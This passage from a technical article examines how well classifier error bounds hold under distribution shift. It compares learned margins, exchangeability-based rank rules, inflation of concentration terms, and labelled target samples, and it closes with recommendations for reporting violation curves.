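At a target violation rate of 10%, the number of violations is close to the nine allowed. At 1%, ATC reaches a coverage of 0.978 and COT only 0.956. The adjustment also substantially increases ATC's mean absolute error, which was 0.067 beforehand. When the adjusted estimates still failed at the 1% target, ATC's were too low by an average of 12.7 percentage points and COT's by 4.8.

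The third row suggests that a learned constant is a poor substitute for the concentration term. The ordinary bound at delta = 0.01 also had one violation, but its mean absolute error was only 0.150. This is probably because the concentration term shrinks as the test set grows, while the learned margin is the same for every shift.

At the 1% target, at least one violation was unavoidable for the shifted estimates. About 80 pairs remain when one dataset is left out, so covering 99% of them means covering them all, and the margin equals the largest gap among them. When the dataset with the largest overall gap is left out, the margin comes from smaller gaps and the bound fails for the pair with that largest gap. A learned margin fails in the same way whenever the next shift is worse than all the earlier ones.

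A margin learned on blurred and pixelated photographs reflects how confidence scores respond to blur and pixelation. A new tissue stain might leave a tumour classifier just as confident but wrong much more often. Nothing in the procedure makes this unlikely, and more blurred photographs would not reveal it.

### Past shifts as a sample of future ones

A learned margin does carry a guarantee if the new shift is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the shifts is equally probable. Suppose the developers of the tumour classifier have labelled results from N earlier hospitals. For each one they compute the gap, which is the measured error minus the estimate. If the new hospital is exchangeable with these, its gap is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. The developers calculate

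k = (1 - delta)(N + 1), rounded up,

and use the k-th smallest past gap as their margin. The new gap exceeds it with probability at most delta.

The margin exists only if k is at most N, which requires at least 1/delta - 1 past hospitals. That is 9 for delta = 0.1, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. With fewer hospitals, even the largest past gap is too small a margin to support the claim, and only a vacuous bound would hold. If whole datasets are the exchangeable units, the smallest delta that ten datasets can support is 1/11, or about 0.09.

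Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, prove guarantees of this kind for prediction sets. One of their methods fits a model on some environments. For each remaining environment, it finds how wide the prediction intervals must be to cover a share 1 - alpha of the cases. It then applies the rank rule to these widths. With probability at least 1 - delta, the resulting intervals cover at least that share of the observed cases in a new environment.

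The environments used for fitting don't count towards N, which is a drawback when there are few environments. A second method refits the model once for each environment, leaving that environment out, so they all count. It tended to give smaller sets when there were few environments, while the first method did better when there were many. In experiments on neurochemical sensing and species classification, Duchi and colleagues found that their methods could be conservative, and they reduced the set sizes by using limited information from the new environment.

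The rank argument does not depend on an assumption about the critic, because a false assumption produces larger gaps, which raise the margin. But its delta is an average over possible collections of past hospitals. If the margin is the largest of 99 independent gaps, the violation rate over future hospitals averages 1%, but the rate exceeds 1% for 37% of collections. Being 95% sure that the rate is below 1% requires 299 hospitals, the same number as when counting clean pairs.

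Few users have close to that many domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method that uses the domains available. It sets a separate threshold for each label in each training domain, and it includes a label in the prediction set if the score passes the threshold from any domain. This amounts to using the margin of the worst training domain. With five exchangeable domains, a sixth would be worse than all of them with probability one in six. That figure is optimistic here because the classifier was trained on the same five domains and probably does better on them than on a new one.

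Choosing among classifiers adds another difficulty, since a user may pick one that did well on past environments by chance. A theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) addresses this for environments drawn independently from one distribution. It concerns how accurately the observed errors reflect the spread of a model's error across environments, and it applies to every model in a class at once.

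Exchangeability fails when the new shift differs systematically from the old ones, for instance if the hospitals that shared labelled results are the ones with the best equipment. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) partly address this problem by scaling the margin to the part of the shift that a user can measure. They analysed 680 replications of social-science experiments at 65 sites and predicted the result at one site from the data at another. Prediction intervals that corrected only for participants' measured characteristics contained the actual result too rarely. But the remaining shift was often no stronger than the measured shift on a standardised scale. Intervals that relied on this pattern had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

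Jin and colleagues limit this finding to settings like theirs, where every site tries to run the same study. They warn that it may not hold if one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. The finding is also about treatment effects, and classifier errors may behave differently.

### Inflating the margin

A user with no past shifts to learn from can still enlarge the concentration term. Multiplying it by a factor f has the same effect as replacing delta with delta^(f²). For example, doubling the term at delta = 0.01 gives the bound for delta = 10^-8, so the violation curve at 10^-8 shows the violation rate that doubling would have produced.

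With 1,000 images on each side, doubling the term adds 10.7 percentage points to every bound, including those that were never at risk of violation. Doubling also protects less as test sets grow. With 10,000 images on each side, the doubled term is only 6.8 points, too little to cover a 10-point shortfall.

Adding a fixed slack b to the bound restores the guarantee at every sample size, provided no shortfall exceeds b. Choosing b is difficult because the guarantee does not cover larger shortfalls. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) analyses a fixed slack for conformal thresholds that use predicted labels in place of the missing target labels. The method it proposes lost less coverage under shift on three image datasets, but its prediction sets were larger.

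*Calibrated inference* (2022) derives an inflation factor from a model of how distributions change. The paper splits the error of an average into sampling variation and a perturbation of the distribution. If the perturbation raises and lowers the probabilities of events at random, it scales the variance of every average by the same factor. An analyst could therefore estimate the factor on quantities with known target values and apply it to a quantity whose target value is unknown. However, the model fits a critic's shortfall badly, because it assumes perturbations with no consistent direction, while a poor surrogate loss or uninformative inputs push the bound in one direction.

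Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured what inflation achieves in practice, for fine-tuning rather than for a classifier under distribution shift. They train a language model on new data and bound the probability that it forgets each of 64 facts it should keep. Their simplified bound uses Freedman's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but uses an estimate of the variance. The bound also relies on a linear approximation of how the model's answers respond to training, which plays the same role as the critic assumption.

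The bound failed in a familiar way. In their main study on new starting states, Su and Zhang grouped facts by the size of the bound and compared it with how often the model forgot them:

| range of the bound | average bound | observed forgetting per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 11% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.42% | 0.78% |
| below 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.32% |

They then multiplied the variance estimate by increasing factors on 45 earlier conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. A fact counts as certified if its bound is below 5%. A condition counts as violating if the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than its bound allows.

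| inflation factor | violating conditions | facts certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 79.6% |
| 8 | 5 | 75.9% |
| 32 | 5 | 68.7% |
| 64 | 2 | 63.8% |
| 128 | 2 | 56.2% |

Even a variance factor of 128 left two violating conditions, and more than a quarter of the facts certified at a factor of 2 were no longer certified. The failures were few but extreme. Across the whole study, the facts that violated the bound had a median spread between runs of 14.6 times the prediction, while a variance factor of 128 covers only sqrt(128), or about 11.3 times. Covering the median failure would take a factor of about 213, which would also widen the bound for every other fact.

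Correcting for the cause of the failures worked better. Before a run, Su and Zhang could measure how much the model's response to training changed along a reference run. Their complete bound subtracts this change from each fact's safety distance and certifies the fact only if the result is positive. It held in all 112 conditions, and the model forgot none of the certified facts in 34,256 pairs of a fact and a test run. But the bound certified only 23.8% of facts, compared with 81.0% for the simplified bound, and most of the facts it excluded were in no danger of being forgotten. Its proof covers only the linear approximation, so its success on real models is an empirical result.

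They also tried an easier safeguard, a screen that used the simplified bound only in conditions where a typical certified fact was far from being forgotten. The screen removed every failure on the earlier conditions, but on new starting states the screened bound failed in 5 of 31 conditions, one more than their criterion allowed. The learned margins of 2023 had the same weakness.

A complete version of the disagreement discrepancy bound would include a term that measures the shortfall, but computing that term requires target labels. The nearest available signal is the validity score, which tracks how smoothly the critic learns to agree with the classifier, but it misses some kinds of shortfall entirely.

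### Adding the chance of a false assumption to delta

Another option is to keep the bound and change its stated violation probability. The true violation probability is at most delta plus the probability that the critic assumption fails, so a user can report that sum, using an upper confidence limit for the second term. The bound stays as tight, but this approach requires a labelled benchmark to estimate how often the assumption fails.

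In Rosenfeld and Garg's results, 22 of 90 bounds failed when computed without the concentration term. If a shortfall caused all 22 failures and the pairs were independent, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate would be about 33%. Adding this to a delta of 0.01 would give a bound a stated failure probability of about 34%.

That is too pessimistic for test sets of the benchmark's size, where the concentration term is large enough to cover most of the shortfalls. A user with similar test sets can report the observed violation rate instead. One violation in 90 pairs at delta = 0.01 gives an upper limit of 5.2% on the violation rate, which already includes sampling error. A user with much larger test sets should expect a rate closer to the first figure.

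The allowance should also match the kind of model and the kind of shift. With domain-adversarial training, 15 of 60 bounds failed at delta = 0.01, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 36%. Matching the shift is harder, because the benchmark's failure rate is a poor guide if the user's shift is unlike anything in the benchmark.

### Labelling some target cases

All of these remedies estimate from other shifts what a modest number of target labels would show directly. With 500 labelled cases drawn at random from the target, Hoeffding's inequality at delta = 0.01 gives a margin of

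sqrt(ln(100) / 1000) = 0.068.

If the tumour classifier gets 100 of the 500 wrong, its error at the second hospital is at most 26.8%. Langford's exact bound lowers this to about 24.5%. The disagreement discrepancy bound in the same example was 40.7% and depended on the critic assumption.

As few as 200 labelled target cases give the same margin at every delta as the concentration term with 1,000 images on each side, without relying on a critic that could overshoot or fall short. Small deltas also become meaningful again. With 500 labels, the margin at delta = 0.001 is 8.3 points, and that delta covers every way the bound can fail, provided the labels are correct and the cases are a random sample of the target.

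Those conditions are easy to break. If pathologists label the clearest images first, the sample is too easy. If the hospital replaces its scanner a month later, the bound applies only to images from the old scanner.

Labels may also arrive too late. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, point out that medical labels are expensive and may not exist yet when a model predicts future events. One of their tasks is predicting whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days.

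Nguyen and colleagues propose an alarm that needs no target labels. It measures how strongly sampled variants of a model disagree with the model's own predictions on new cases, and it goes off when the disagreement exceeds a high quantile of the values from resampled source data. If nothing has shifted, the false alarm rate is about the chosen level. Their proof that the alarm detects harmful shifts requires further assumptions, so the absence of an alarm does not guarantee the absence of a harmful shift. A hospital could still use such an alarm to decide when to pay for labels.

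### Using labels to confirm the assumption

Rosenfeld and Garg's test, based on their Corollary E.2, can also use target labels to confirm that the critic assumption held. If the assumption were false, the true target error would exceed the true source error plus the critic's true discrepancy, so the measured target error would be unlikely to fall far below the measured sum. A large enough shortfall therefore confirms the assumption.

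In the tumour example, the source error and the critic's discrepancy add up to 30%, and the target error is 20%, which leaves a gap of 10 points. With 1,000 images on each side and delta = 10^-6, the corollary requires a gap of 23.5 points to confirm the assumption, so the observed gap is too small. With 10,000 images on each side, it requires 7.4 points, so the observed gap is large enough.

By then the hospital hardly needs to confirm the assumption about the critic, because even 1,000 labelled target images give a direct margin of 8.3 points at delta = 10^-6, and so a bound of 28.3% that doesn't depend on the assumption. Confirmation is more useful to someone who wants to know how often the assumption holds across many shifts.

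At delta = 10^-6, Rosenfeld and Garg confirmed 55.7% of shift-model pairs with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits, which is consistent with 39 and 18 of 70 pairs. The other 31 and 52 are unresolved, so the share of failures could be anywhere from zero to 44% with features and from zero to 74% with logits. A less strict test would settle more pairs. Raising delta to about 0.00014 for each pair would reduce the required gap by a fifth and still keep the total chance of a false confirmation over 70 pairs at 1%.

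### What to report with a violation curve

Most of the open questions about the published curves come from missing details that would fit in a short table. A report of a violation curve should give:

- **The number of pairs, shifts and datasets.** *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) trains 84 predictors from 28 ways of assigning hospitals or care units to training and testing. It notes that these assignments share sites and so "are not independent replications". A binomial test that treated the 84 as independent would overstate the evidence.
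- **Separate curves for each stratum.** Training method and critic inputs matter most for the disagreement discrepancy bound. Test-set size matters too, because the same shortfall causes more violations in a larger test set.
- **The range of delta, on a logarithmic axis, with violation counts.** The smallest delta on the plot should be one that the number of pairs can test.
- **Confidence intervals, and how they treat dependence.** It also helps to state what the test could have detected. Su and Zhang report that their test for a single fact with a bound of 5% has an 80% chance of finding a violation only if the true forgetting probability is at least 30.4%.
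- **The share of vacuous bounds and the average distance from the true error.** A low violation rate is unimpressive if many of the bounds are 100%.
- **Which choices came before the results.** Su and Zhang saved their main bounds to disk before each condition's first test run, so nobody could adjust those bounds to fit the outcome.
- **The gap and both sample sizes for every pair.** With these three numbers per pair, readers can redraw the curve at any delta and for any stratum.
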